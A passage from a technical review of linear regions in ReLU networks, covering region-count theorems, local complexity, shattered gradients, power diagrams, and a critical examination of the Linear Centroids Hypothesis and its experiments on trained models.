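Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, tested a larger example, a known construction that uses $3n + 4$ units to make a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, the number of pieces dropped sharply. A sufficiently small change still preserves every region, as Montúfar and colleagues say, but the change must be smaller for a finer sawtooth.

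### How many regions networks usually have

Training starts from random weights, which rarely line up in this way. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to its length and to the total number of units. This number hardly depends on how the units are arranged into layers.

As the input moves along the line, a unit switches each time its weighted sum crosses zero. For the unit to switch many times, the sum needs either steep slopes or a bias that lines its swings up with zero. Standard initialisation keeps the slopes moderate and doesn't align the biases this way, so each unit adds roughly the same number of boundaries on average, whether it is in the first layer or the tenth.

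Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, extend the result to whole regions. For a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs, where $N \ge d$, and for any sufficiently large cube in the input space,

$$\frac{\text{expected number of regions in the cube}}{\text{volume of the cube}} \le \frac{(TN)^d}{d!}.$$

The constant $T$ depends on how steep the units' sums are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth affects $T$ only indirectly, for instance if a very deep and narrow network has unusually steep sums. Apart from $T$, the right-hand side is the count for a single layer of $N$ units.

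They also tested whether training could increase the number of regions. A network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units was trained to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task for which more regions should help. The theory predicts about $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions for 96 units, and the untrained networks had roughly that many. After 2,000 passes through the data, the number had risen by only a small factor, though it rose more when there was more to memorise. When the task became too hard, the network failed to learn it and did not form many more regions. The same architecture can have at least 34.7 million regions, according to the formula of Montúfar and colleagues.

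The results were similar for networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. In one test, the researchers gave some of the training images random labels, trained another network with three layers of 32 units, and counted the regions along lines through its input space. They found about as many regions as units, roughly 96. The largest possible number is far higher. The first layer's 32 units cut a line into at most 33 intervals, and each further layer cuts every interval into at most 33, so the limit is $33^3 = 35{,}937$. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* gives a limit of the same form, $(m+1)^\ell$ for $\ell$ layers of at most $m$ units, on how many boundaries lie between any two regions.

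For the digits, the evidence comes from these counts along lines and planes. The images have 784 pixels, and when a network has fewer units than inputs, the theorem allows $2^N$ regions, one for every possible pattern. A single layer of 96 units already has all $2^{96}$ regions for almost any weights, so depth can't add more in the full input space. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that $T$ stays moderate during training. It excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, as convolutional networks do, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

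For claim A, this means that the longer run is finer mainly because it contains more units. In the plane, a first layer of 32 units has at most 529 regions. The average count is about 2,000 for two such layers and about 4,600 for three. A single layer of 64 or 96 units should give much the same numbers. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth affects how much the count varies around the average. A single layer has the same number of regions for almost all weights, whereas the count for a deeper network changes from one random draw of the weights to the next.

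Depth doesn't make the typical region's shape more complicated either. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes*, counted the faces (flat sides) of regions and found few, both before and after training. They attribute this to later boundaries cutting regions that are already small, so that two new boundaries seldom cross inside the same region.

A straight cut through a polygon with $k$ sides produces two polygons with a total of $k + 4$ sides, because it splits two of the original sides and adds one new side to each piece. Cutting a hexagon gives pieces with an average of five sides, and cutting a triangle gives an average of three and a half. Repeated cuts therefore move the average towards four, the limit for the plane given in the previous section.

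Fan and colleagues also construct a network whose regions have many faces on average, by making all the first-layer boundaries meet at one point. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* excludes networks with such coincidental intersections, which have probability zero when weights are drawn randomly, and proves its limit on the average number of faces for all other networks.

### Regions near the training data

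A count over a whole plane or cube gives equal weight to places where no real input ever falls. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, measure the density of boundaries around the data instead. They add a little random noise to every bias, work out how much boundary lies on average in a tiny ball around an input, and average the result over the data. This local complexity is approximately

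$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\;\rho_i(z_i(x))\;a_i(x)\,\big],$$

with one term for each unit. Here $z_i$ is the unit's weighted sum without its bias, $\rho_i$ is the probability density of the threshold at which the noisy unit switches, and $a_i(x)$ is 1 if a chain of active units connects unit $i$ to the output and 0 otherwise. A unit contributes most when it is close to switching at typical inputs, when its sum changes steeply there and when it can affect the output.

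Unlike the number of patterns, this measure can fall when we add a layer. If the new layer's units are all off around the data, no chain reaches the output and every earlier unit drops out of the sum. The pattern still changes when an input crosses a boundary from an earlier layer, but the output no longer does.

Training can also reduce the number of boundaries. In an experiment published in 2024, Humayun and colleagues found that the number of regions near the training data dropped markedly very late in training, while the network became harder to fool with small changes to the input. Patel and Montúfar built on this result and report similar experiments. They prove that local complexity is lower in networks whose hidden layers represent the data with few dimensions, as measured by the rank of the Jacobian from the input to each hidden layer. They also prove that local complexity limits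 how much the network's output can vary over the data.

This late drop doesn't conflict with the stable counts of Hanin and Rolnick, who trained their digit classifiers for only 20 passes through the data. During that training, they measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest boundary. It stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units, growing at first and then shrinking. They speculate that a network first learns general patterns with larger regions and then fits individual examples with smaller ones.

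Even where a partition is coarser near the data, the regions there can have many neighbours. In experiments on trained networks, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* found that regions containing data points had more neighbours on average than empty regions. The whole partition can become coarser around the data during training, but this does not affect the refinement proof, which compares two runs of layers in one network at one moment. At every stage of training, layers 1–3 divide the input at least as finely as layers 1–2.

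### When finer means noisier

A partition marks where the local linear rule may change, but not by how much. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that the size of the change depends strongly on depth in untrained networks. For their simplest networks, which had one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, they computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

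With one hidden layer, the slope varied like a random walk, so nearby inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so even nearby inputs had unrelated slopes. A 50-layer residual network, which has skip connections, fell between the two.

Their analysis splits the slope into paths. A path runs through one unit in each layer and contributes the product of the weights along it, but it is active only if all of its units are on. Suppose that half the units in each layer are on for any given input and a quarter are on for both of two inputs, as if each unit were on or off at random, independently for each input. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of all paths is then active for one input, and $(1/4)^L$ is active for both. Random weights make different paths uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two slopes is the number of paths active for both inputs divided by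 the number active for one, which is $(1/2)^L$, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

A skip connection adds a route that is open for every input. In a simple residual network, each layer doubles the variance of the slope and multiplies the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation falls by a factor of 3/4 per layer. Batch normalisation slows the decay much further, especially together with a factor $\beta$ that scales down what each layer adds to the copy carried by the skip connection:

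| Untrained network | How the correlation falls with depth | Value at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | $(1/2)^L$ | about $10^{-30}$ |
| Residual, no batch normalisation | $(3/4)^L$ | about $3 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 1$ | roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.1 |
| Residual, batch normalisation, $\beta = 0.1$ | roughly $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$ | 0.7 |

Balduzzi and colleagues add up the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to one unit. This sum is one entry of the centroid for the run of layers from that unit's layer to the output, so their result applies directly to centroids. In an untrained plain network, the centroids of two typical inputs have less in common as the run gets longer.

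Balduzzi and colleagues link shattering to the exponential number of regions that deep networks can have. This explanation is doubtful for ordinary random networks because the later averages show that they don't have exponentially many regions. The size of each change explains shattering better. In a single layer of 4,800 units with half of them on, switching one unit changes one of about 2,400 terms in the slope. In 24 layers of 200 units, about 100 units are on in each layer, so about a hundredth of the active paths pass through each active unit. Each switch therefore affects a share of the paths 24 times as large as in the single layer.

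Normalisation also creates more switches. Without it, the units in the 50th layer of a plain network were mostly either on for every input or off for every input. Batch normalisation recentres each unit's sums around zero, which puts the switching point in the middle of their swings, where random biases rarely put it. Most units were then on for about half the inputs and switched on and off repeatedly along the line. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires the biases to remain spread out even when all the weights are known.

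The coin-toss assumption holds on average in networks with batch normalisation, but without normalisation two inputs share more active units in deeper layers, so the correlation should fall more slowly than $(1/2)^L$. The assumption also describes only typical pairs of inputs. Very close inputs can lie in the same linear region, where their slopes are identical at any depth.

Shattering also appears with real images. Balduzzi and colleagues fed batches of 256 small photographs to untrained convolutional networks of up to 50 layers and compared the gradients. In two-layer networks, the photographs formed visible groups with similar gradients. These groups quickly disappeared as plain networks got deeper, but were still visible in a 50-layer residual network.

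A finer description is worse if the local rule differs as much between two photographs of the same thing as between photographs of different things, because the extra differences are then noise. A longer run of layers therefore gives useful detail only if inputs that share a property still have similar local rules.

Noise of this kind also seems to make training harder. Balduzzi and colleagues designed starting weights that make a ReLU network behave like a linear one at first, so that its Jacobian is the same for all inputs. Plain networks with nearly 200 layers then learned to classify the photographs about as well as residual networks did. With standard starting weights, plain ReLU networks of that depth scored below the 40% that a linear model reaches. The researchers expect shattering to decrease during training, but they analyzed only the starting point, so their analysis doesn't show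 how noisy a trained network's Jacobians are.

### What a longer run need not add

In the three-unit network, adding layer 2 doesn't increase the number of distinct affine maps. Layer 1 has a different map on each of the four quadrants, namely $(x_1, x_2)$, $(x_1, 0)$, $(0, x_2)$ and $(0, 0)$. The two layers together have seven patterns. In four of them (110, 100, 010 and 000), $g$ is off and the output is zero, so they share the zero map. The three patterns with $g$ on each have their own map, which makes four maps in all. The zero map covers parts of all four quadrants, so the partition by distinct maps does not refine the quadrants. Claim A fails here if we count maps instead of patterns.

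Hanin and Rolnick prove that each piece of the final function consists of one or more activation regions, so there are never more pieces than regions. They also show that for almost all weights, most activation regions have different maps. So many regions merge in the three-unit network because its second layer has only one unit, and when that unit is off, nothing before it affects the output. The units in a wide layer are rarely all off at once.

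The folding that multiplies regions also erases distinctions. After two tent-map layers, the inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 all produce 0.8. Later layers receive only this output, so they cannot distinguish the four inputs. A longer pattern still separates 0.3 from 0.7 because it records every switch along the way, including that of the first-layer unit that switches at 1/2. Montúfar and colleagues point out that max pooling in image classifiers merges inputs in a similar way, by giving the same output for different patches within a pooling window. Losing a cat's exact position is an advantage if the task is to recognise the cat anywhere in the picture.

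Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so two inputs that produce the same activations at one layer also produce the same activations at every later layer. The mutual information between the network's input and a layer's activations therefore cannot increase with depth. For residual networks, "activations" must include everything that the skip connections carry forward. The pattern of a longer run of layers can still hold more information than the pattern of a shorter one, because it covers more layers.

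Later layers can, however, make information easier to use. Suppose we want to know whether $x$ lies between 1/8 and 3/8 or between 5/8 and 7/8. The value of $x$ determines the answer, but no single threshold on $x$ gives it. After two tent-map layers, the output is above 1/2 exactly on those two intervals, so a single threshold is enough. A linear classifier on a later layer may therefore succeed where one on an earlier layer fails, even though the later layer holds less information.

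A dataset also limits how much refinement matters in practice. A set of 60,000 small greyscale images can occupy at most 60,000 regions, far fewer than even a first layer of a hundred units can have. If the first layer already gives each image its own pattern, adding layers to the run leaves the number of occupied regions unchanged. It is then more useful to measure how similar the local rules of different images are than to count regions.

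Many regions are interchangeable. In *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) clustered the regions of networks trained on handwritten digits and kept much of the accuracy. They conclude that the number of regions is an imperfect measure of a network's complexity. They also found that a single affine map could relate the regions of two networks trained on the same task while keeping accuracy high, so some of what the regions have in common comes from the task rather than from one network's particular boundaries.

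Of the quantities below, claim A is a theorem about the activation patterns. The numbers come from adding layer 2 to layer 1 in the three-unit network:

| | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | In general, adding a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patterns | 4 | 7 | never lowers the number |
| Patterns among the four points (±2, ±2) | 4 | 4 | never lowers the number, which cannot exceed the number of points |
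| Distinct affine maps | 4 | 4 | can raise or lower the number |
| Outputs for (2, 3) and (3, 2) | different | both 4 | can make different outputs equal, but not equal outputs different |

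## Turning regions into features

Almost every input to a realistic network has a linear region to itself. Balestriero and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on several datasets and never found two images in the same region, at either the start or the end of training. Images shared regions only when the researchers made the networks much smaller and looked at the first few layers. A feature is something that many inputs have in common, so it must correspond to a group of regions.

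Grouping regions is more feasible than their number suggests, because they aren't independent. A layer of a hundred units has only a hundred weight vectors and a hundred biases, however many regions it has. Changing one unit therefore alters many regions at once, as Balestriero and colleagues point out, and regions with similar activation patterns use mostly the same weights.

One way to group regions is to compare their activation patterns. Another is to condense the local linear map at each input into a vector, called the centroid, and compare the centroids. Both methods work for any run of consecutive layers, so in principle either could show whether a longer run has finer features than a shorter one.

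### Clusters of activation patterns

Black and colleagues record which units are on in layers $L$ to $L+K$. This pattern identifies a region in the input space of layer $L$. They compare two patterns by their Hamming distance, which is the number of entries that differ. Neighbouring regions have a distance of 1, because a single unit switches at the boundary between them. All other units stay on or off as before, so the layers should apply similar linear maps in the two regions unless the switching unit has unusually large weights. A network can treat two inputs alike by mapping them to nearby regions, and Black and colleagues take such a group of regions to be a feature.

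Hamming distance is only a rough measure of how similar two maps are. In the three-unit network of the earlier sections, layer 2 computes $g = \max\{h_1 + h_2 - 1, 0\}$ from the two units of layer 1. The regions 111 and 100 are both at distance 1 from 110. Going from 110 to 111 turns $g$ on and changes the output from zero to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, but going from 110 to 100 turns $h_2$ off and leaves the output at zero. Hamming distance also gives every unit the same weight, so a layer of 4,000 units can count for ten times as much as a layer of 400, whatever the two layers do.

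Black and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a program that finds dense clusters of points, on the image classifier InceptionV1 and on GPT-2 small, an early language model. They first clustered the activations, taking one vector from a fixed position in each image, or one for each word or word fragment in a text. Most of the clusters seemed to them to have a single meaning. For instance, some clusters in InceptionV1's layer inception4c corresponded to particular kinds of animal, and some in the later layers of GPT-2 small corresponded to strings of DNA letters or particular emotional states.

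They also clustered GPT-2's activation patterns by Hamming distance. In early layers, "http" and "https" fell into the same cluster. In later layers, one cluster contained different terms for the groups of patients in medical trials. This result is a little surprising because a pattern doesn't record how strongly each unit responds. The pattern still retains much of that information, because each entry places the input on one side of a boundary, and thousands of entries together confine it to a small region.

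Black and colleagues compared clusters with directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small. They extracted 64 directions from the layer's activations with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites data as sums of a few non-negative parts, and checked which pattern clusters lay closest to each direction. The directions mostly had one meaning each, and the same was true in InceptionV1. If the meaning of a direction depended strongly on the region, a single direction should have run through clusters with unrelated meanings. In these layers, a well-chosen direction therefore works about as well as a group of regions.

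The patterns in this comparison came from a single layer, although the definition allows runs of several layers. To test claim A, that a larger sub-network gives finer features, we would have to cluster the same texts twice, for example by their patterns in layer 4 and then in layers 4–8. The longer patterns would separate at least as many texts, but the clusters might still get worse, because the added entries might reflect differences unrelated to meaning.

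### Boundaries between classes

If regions matter for meaning, a trained network should put more boundaries between a dog and a car than between two dogs. Black and colleagues tested this in InceptionV1 by dividing the Hamming distance between two images' patterns by the ordinary distance between their activations. The division is needed because images of different classes are further apart in activation space and would have more boundaries between them even if the boundaries were evenly spread.

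The density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but statistically significant ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-46}$). An untrained network did not have a lower density within classes, so the effect comes from training. The effect was larger in layers closer to the output. Black and colleagues explain this by the kind of feature each layer represents. Two photographs of dogs may contain different lines and curves, but both contain fur and a dog's face.

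This growth with depth is closer to claim B, that early layers are coarse and later ones fine, than to claim A. Black and colleagues' pictures of inception5a use the patterns of all the layers from inception5a to the output. If the density measurements do the same, then starting at a later layer gives a shorter run of layers, and the shorter runs separate the classes more clearly. A longer run has more boundaries in total, but a larger share of them may concern details irrelevant to the class.

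A third experiment supported the theory only in part. Black and colleagues multiplied all of an image's activations in a hidden layer by the same number, which leaves their direction unchanged but can change the network's answer. When they scaled up the activations for a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They had predicted that the answer would tend to change where the scaled activations crossed many boundaries.

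Boundary density did indeed peak at about half the original size of the activations. The same peak appeared along random directions, though not in untrained networks. As the activations were scaled up, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, even though the predicted class still changed. So the boundaries show how far activations along a direction can be scaled down before their meaning changes, but not how far they can be scaled up.

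The predicted class can change within a single region because the same linear rule can give different answers for different inputs. Suppose the scores of two classes are $3 + t$ and $1 + 2t$, where $t$ is the scaling factor. The first class scores higher at $t = 1$ and the second at $t = 3$ without any unit switching, so the input never crosses a boundary where the rule changes.

### Objections to regions

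Some critics doubt that regions add anything to the older view that features are directions. On that view, the activations after each nonlinearity have meaningful directions, and the nonlinearity turns one layer's directions into new ones in the next. Evidence that networks use their nonlinearities is therefore compatible with it. Every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they are the right unit for interpretation.

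Transformers raise a further difficulty because they normalise the activations before each block reads them. Rescaling a vector keeps its direction but can move it into another region, so normalisation should encourage a network to store meaning in directions. The researchers accepted that normalisation may have this effect, but replied that the region and direction views can overlap. If all boundaries pass through the origin, each region is a cone, and rescaling never moves a vector out of it. They added that each layer remains nonlinear, so an explanation has to deal with the nonlinearities somewhere.

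The clustering experiments grouped whole activation vectors, so they show that similar inputs have similar representations, which few would dispute. They did not test whether a single direction with several unrelated meanings breaks up into stretches with one meaning each, which would be more surprising.

Clustering also puts each input into a single group, even though a photograph of a duck on a sunny day has at least two features. If we treat features as directions, we can add "sunny" to "duck". Black and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of clustering, and describe it as a sparse code in which only one feature can be active at a time. They suggest looking for directions among the patterns, so that each input could contain several, but they expect these directions to interfere whenever they involve the same units. They are unsure whether what regions add is worth the extra complexity.

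A more radical proposal is to drop regions and study the function that a run of layers computes. The regions of a ReLU network are the linear pieces of this function. Smooth networks also compute such a function, though patterns can be extended to them too, by replacing the ones and zeros with numbers in between. We can test whether the network treats two inputs the same way by comparing the function's derivatives at the two points, instead of counting the boundaries between them. Comparing centroids is similar because it compares the local linear maps directly, so a switch that doesn't change the output isn't counted.

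### Power diagrams

The name "centroid" comes from a way of drawing the regions. A Voronoi diagram starts from a set of points and assigns every other point in the space to the nearest of them. A power diagram gives each of the starting points, its centroids $\mu_q$, a number $\tau_q$ called its radius, and assigns $x$ to the region with the smallest value of

$$\|x - \mu_q\|^2 - \tau_q.$$

A larger radius enlarges a region at the expense of the others.

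Balestriero and colleagues prove that the regions of a single layer form a power diagram. For ReLU units, the proof is short. Add up the outputs of all the units in the layer. Each unit contributes either its weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger, so the total is

$$\max_S \sum_{k \in S} (w_k \cdot x + b_k),$$

where $S$ ranges over all possible sets of units. The set that gives the maximum consists of the units that are on. Write $\mu_S$ for the sum of the weight vectors in $S$ and $b_S$ for the sum of the biases, and set $\tau_S = \|\mu_S\|^2 + 2b_S$. Then

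$$\|x - \mu_S\|^2 - \tau_S = \|x\|^2 - 2(\mu_S \cdot x + b_S).$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ is the same for every $S$, so the left side is smallest where the layer's total is largest. (Some formulas in Balestriero and colleagues' paper give the radius the opposite sign. The sign here is the one that fits a radius we subtract.)

The layer from the first section, with the units $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, shows how much the radii matter. For the input (1, 1), these four regions have the smallest values:

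| Region | Centroid | Squared distance from (1, 1) | Radius | Distance minus radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | (1.4, −2.6) | 13.12 | 19.52 | −6.4 |
| 010 | (−0.9, −0.7) | 6.50 | 10.90 | −4.4 |
| 111 | (1.4, 0.4) | 0.52 | 2.92 | −2.4 |
| 011 | (−0.9, 2.3) | 5.30 | 5.70 | −0.4 |

We correctly place the input in region 110, although that region's centroid is the furthest of the seven from the input. If we ignored the radii, we would put it in region 111. A centroid can lie outside its own region. The centroid of region 111 is (1.4, 0.4), where $\gamma$ is off, so it lies in region 110.

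It is better to think of a centroid as a description of the local linear map. It is the sum of the rows of the Jacobian,

$$\mu = J^\top \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Equivalently, it is the gradient of the sum of all the outputs. Backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in a network, gives it in a single backward pass, without ever writing out the Jacobian. If the run starts at an image, the centroid has one entry per pixel value, so we can display it as a picture. Balestriero and colleagues note that this picture is the sum of the saliency maps of the individual outputs, each of which shows how sensitive one output is to every pixel.

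### Centroids of longer runs

The Jacobian of a run is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. If we split off the first layer, then $J = J_{\text{rest}} J_{\text{first}}$, and the centroid of the run is

$$\mu = J_{\text{first}}^\top \, \mu_{\text{rest}}.$$

We take the centroid of the remaining layers, which lies in the first layer's output space, and map it back to the input space with the first layer's transposed Jacobian.

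In the three-unit network, layer 2 has two centroids in its own input space, (1, 1) where $g$ is on and (0, 0) where it is off. The first layer's Jacobian keeps the coordinates whose units are on and sets the others to zero. Carrying the centroid (1, 1) back through this Jacobian gives (1, 1) in region 111, (1, 0) in region 101 and (0, 1) in region 011. The longer run therefore has three centroids where layer 2 has one. In the four regions where $g$ is off, every centroid is zero. As with affine maps, adding a layer can split centroids or merge them, so claim A isn't a theorem about centroids.

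In a longer run of layers, each region of the earlier layers contains its own power diagram, which Balestriero and colleagues call a subdivision. The regions of the whole run don't generally form a single power diagram. The researchers also displayed the centroids of one image at successive depths in a trained residual network, and reported that the radius comes to dominate and pushes the centroid away from its region.

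### The Linear Centroids Hypothesis

Walker and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that a feature consists of linear regions whose boundaries are roughly parallel. They argue that this is equivalent to the regions' centroids lying roughly on a line.

To see the connection, take two neighbouring regions with centroids $\mu$ and $\mu'$. The sum of the outputs is $\mu \cdot x + c$ in the first and $\mu' \cdot x + c'$ in the second. It is a continuous function, so the two formulas must agree everywhere on the shared boundary:

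$$(\mu - \mu') \cdot x + (c - c') = 0.$$

This is a hyperplane perpendicular to $\mu - \mu'$. If we walk through several regions whose boundaries are all parallel, each crossing shifts the centroid along the same direction, so all the centroids lie on one line. Conversely, if the centroids lie on one line and consecutive ones are different, every boundary is perpendicular to that line, so the boundaries are parallel.

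The boundaries only have to be nearly parallel. Walker and colleagues require the cosine of the angle between the boundaries' perpendiculars to be at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Each crossing then moves the centroid sideways by at most about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ times the length of the step. For example, if the boundaries are within about eight degrees of one another, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the sideways movement is at most about 14% of the step's length.

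The theorem is weaker for longer runs of layers. When the feature belongs to a later layer, the earlier layers map its line of centroids back with a different matrix in each of their regions, so one line can become many. In the three-unit network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in layer 2's input space becomes three lines from the origin, ending at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Walker and colleagues' proof allows one line for every region of the earlier layers. If each image has its own region, this could mean one line per image, which would make the result trivial. Training would have to keep the number of lines small.

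The argument also depends on the regions being neighbours. In practice, researchers compute centroids for a collection of images or texts, and thousands of boundaries may separate any two of them. If the centroids of three distant regions lie on a line, we can't infer anything about the boundaries between them.

Nor does lying on a line mean pointing the same way. Walker and colleagues describe a feature informally as a set of inputs whose local maps align, as measured by the cosine between their centroids. Consider the function

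$$\max\{x_1,\; x_2,\; \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + 1\}.$$

It has three regions, and the two boundaries between them, $x_1 - x_2 = 2$ and $x_2 - x_1 = 2$, are parallel. The centroids (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) lie on a line, so the three regions form one feature under the hypothesis. But the cosine between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is zero. Conversely, the vectors (1, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in nearly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.98, but are far from lying on a line.

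Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, usually subtracts the average first, so it can find a line anywhere in the space. Comparing cosines can miss a line that doesn't pass through the origin, because cosines compare directions measured from the origin.

The case for centroids also uses a lemma about when a network can distinguish two sets of inputs. According to the lemma, if the two sets have consistently different activation patterns, a hyperplane must separate their activations at some layer. The proof assumes that a single unit is on for one set and off for the other, but patterns can differ without such a unit.

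The lemma holds for differences that one unit detects, but a distinction can also lie in a combination of units. For example, suppose the three-unit network receives two sets of points, with (2, 2) and (−2, −2) in the first and (2, −2) and (−2, 2) in the second. The first set produces the patterns 111 and 000, and the second produces 101 and 011. The sets share no pattern, but every unit is on for at least one point in each set. No straight line separates the sets in the input plane or in layer 1, where the activations are (2, 2) and (0, 0) for the first set and (2, 0) and (0, 2) for the second. No threshold separates them at the output either, because the first set gives 3 and 0 and the second gives 1 and 1.

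### What the sum of the rows loses

The Jacobian of a network with a thousand outputs has a thousand rows, and the centroid keeps only their sum. If one output is $x_1$ and another is $-x_1$, their rows cancel and the centroid is zero, although both outputs depend on the input. A classifier that ends in softmax has a zero centroid for every input, because its output probabilities always add up to one.

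We can avoid this by stopping at the scores that go into the softmax, but adding the same quantity to every score then changes the centroid without changing any of the probabilities. Part of the centroid can therefore reflect something that has no effect on the prediction. The usual loss function for classifiers pushes the scores up and down by amounts that add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors at its random starting value. The centroid of the whole network depends on the earlier layers through this random mixture. Other optimisers and weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, do change the sum, but not because changing it helps the classifier.

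The centroid of a run that ends inside the network also depends on how its outputs are scaled. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a hidden unit's weights and bias by ten and divide the weights that read from it by ten. The network still computes the same function, but the unit now counts ten times as much in the centroid of every run that ends at its layer. Rotating the outputs can have an even larger effect. The outputs $(x_1, x_2)$ have the centroid (1, 1). Rotated by 45 degrees, they become $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the centroid becomes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, whose entry for $x_2$ is zero even though both outputs depend on $x_2$. A linear layer that follows can undo the rotation, so the two versions are equivalent for the rest of the network.

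The same research group had earlier treated the centroid as a convenient summary. In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) studied networks that suddenly improve late in training, and linked the improvement to Jacobians whose rows are all multiples of the input. Full Jacobians take a lot of computation, so the researchers often checked only whether the centroid was a multiple of the input, which they describe as a weaker property. For the input (1, 0), a Jacobian with rows (1, 5) and (0, −5) passes the weaker test because its rows add up to (1, 0), but neither row is a multiple of the input.

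Even with a single output, where nothing can cancel, centroids can miss a feature that a network uses. In region 111 of the three-unit network, the output is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, so it depends only on the sum of the inputs. The centroid is (1, 1) throughout the region, so a classifier given only centroids can't distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 20. Walker and colleagues count a feature as used only when units switch because of it. Their definition therefore excludes features that affect the output only linearly, such as this sum, however much the output depends on them. The activations do contain the sum, so centroids are better seen as an addition to activations than as a replacement.

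The hypothesis also leaves out the radii, which Walker and colleagues list as future work. Two layers with the same weights and different biases have the same possible centroids, but their boundaries lie in different places. We can therefore determine a boundary's orientation from the centroids alone, but not its position.

### Tests on trained networks

The most direct test is the coloured-clothing experiment from the first section, in which Walker and colleagues could control how useful the colour was. They trained a convolutional network on several versions of the FashionMNIST dataset with ten colours, from one in which the colour revealed the type of clothing to one in which it was random. A linear classifier could predict the colour from the activations in every version, but it could predict it from the centroids only to the extent that the colour helped with the task.

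This is good evidence that centroids can leave out information that a network carries along without using. We would expect this, because a property that affects neither the switching of units nor the slopes of smooth ones leaves the Jacobian unchanged. Properties that the network uses linearly, or whose effects on different outputs cancel, are a harder case for centroids. The colour test deliberately excludes both, so we can't use it to estimate how often centroids miss something important.

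The researchers also studied how centroids are arranged. In the fourth layer of a pretrained ResNet50, an image classifier, centroids for images of two textures separated into two directions under principal component analysis. The researchers then trained a small digit classifier, moved gradually from one image to another, and measured how many dimensions the nearby centroids occupied. The number fell more on the way from a 3 to a 6 than from a 4 to a 9, which look more alike. Activations did not show this difference. These experiments covered only two textures and two pairs of digits, so they illustrate the pattern but do not measure how common it is.

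Walker and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on the last feed-forward block of DINOv2, a vision transformer, one on centroids and one on activations. The images came from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. A linear classifier given only each image's active dictionary entries recognised new images better with the centroid dictionary, and more of that dictionary's entries were active on new images. They also looked up the eight nearest neighbours of one golf-ball photograph. The centroid dictionary returned only white balls with black text, while the activation dictionary's results included orange balls.

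Walker and colleagues then compared the DINOv2 dictionaries with those of DINOv3, a newer model. Most entries of the centroid dictionary had a close match in direction, but for many entries of the activation dictionary, the best match had a cosine of only about 0.4. They regard the unmatched entries as spurious because they expect DINOv3 to refine the features of DINOv2. However, two separately trained models may use their coordinates differently, so a real feature could point in different directions in each. Two nearly parallel entries also may not respond to the same images.

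Centroids can also help identify the units that matter for a feature. The method changes one unit, recomputes the centroid and measures how far the centroid moves relative to its length. Walker and colleagues tried this on a unit in GPT-2 Large that earlier researchers had found by intervening on every unit in a layer. The unit helps the model predict the word "an", for instance after a text about picking fruit from an apple tree. When Walker and colleagues averaged the effect over 256 points near the activations for the last word, the unit ranked at about the 99.8th percentile of the 5,120 units in its block, which left about ten candidates. That would save a lot of work, but they knew in advance which block to search and tested only one known unit.

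The test on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, is harder to interpret. Using texts without factual content, Walker and colleagues built a classifier from the difference between two averages at the twelfth layer, one for likely words and one for unlikely words. The classifier sorted true statements from false ones better with centroids than with activations, and they conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a truthful statement. But the classifier was built to detect only how likely text is under the model. True statements are often likelier than false ones, so the result would look the same if centroids carried more information about likelihood than activations do.

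Finally, the researchers displayed centroids as pictures to show what a network responds to in a single photograph. The centroid of one image was noisy, but averaging the centroids of many slightly altered copies gave a much clearer picture. This fits the earlier finding that the slopes of deep networks can vary erratically between nearby inputs. The averaged pictures were even clearer for networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their input. They contained nothing recognisable when the network had random weights. Some other saliency methods fail this check because they give similar pictures for trained and untrained networks.

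Walker and colleagues say using centroids takes around 10–15% longer than using activations. Their timings agree for DINOv2, where extraction took 8.7 seconds instead of 7.8, and for the digit classifier, which took 881 seconds instead of 771. On Llama, however, centroids took 2,329 seconds, almost five times as long as the 470 seconds for activations. The researchers call this difference minor compared with loading the model and saving the activations. But loading happens once, while centroids have to be computed for every text, so the difference would dominate in a study of millions of texts.

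## Do later layers draw finer distinctions in trained networks?

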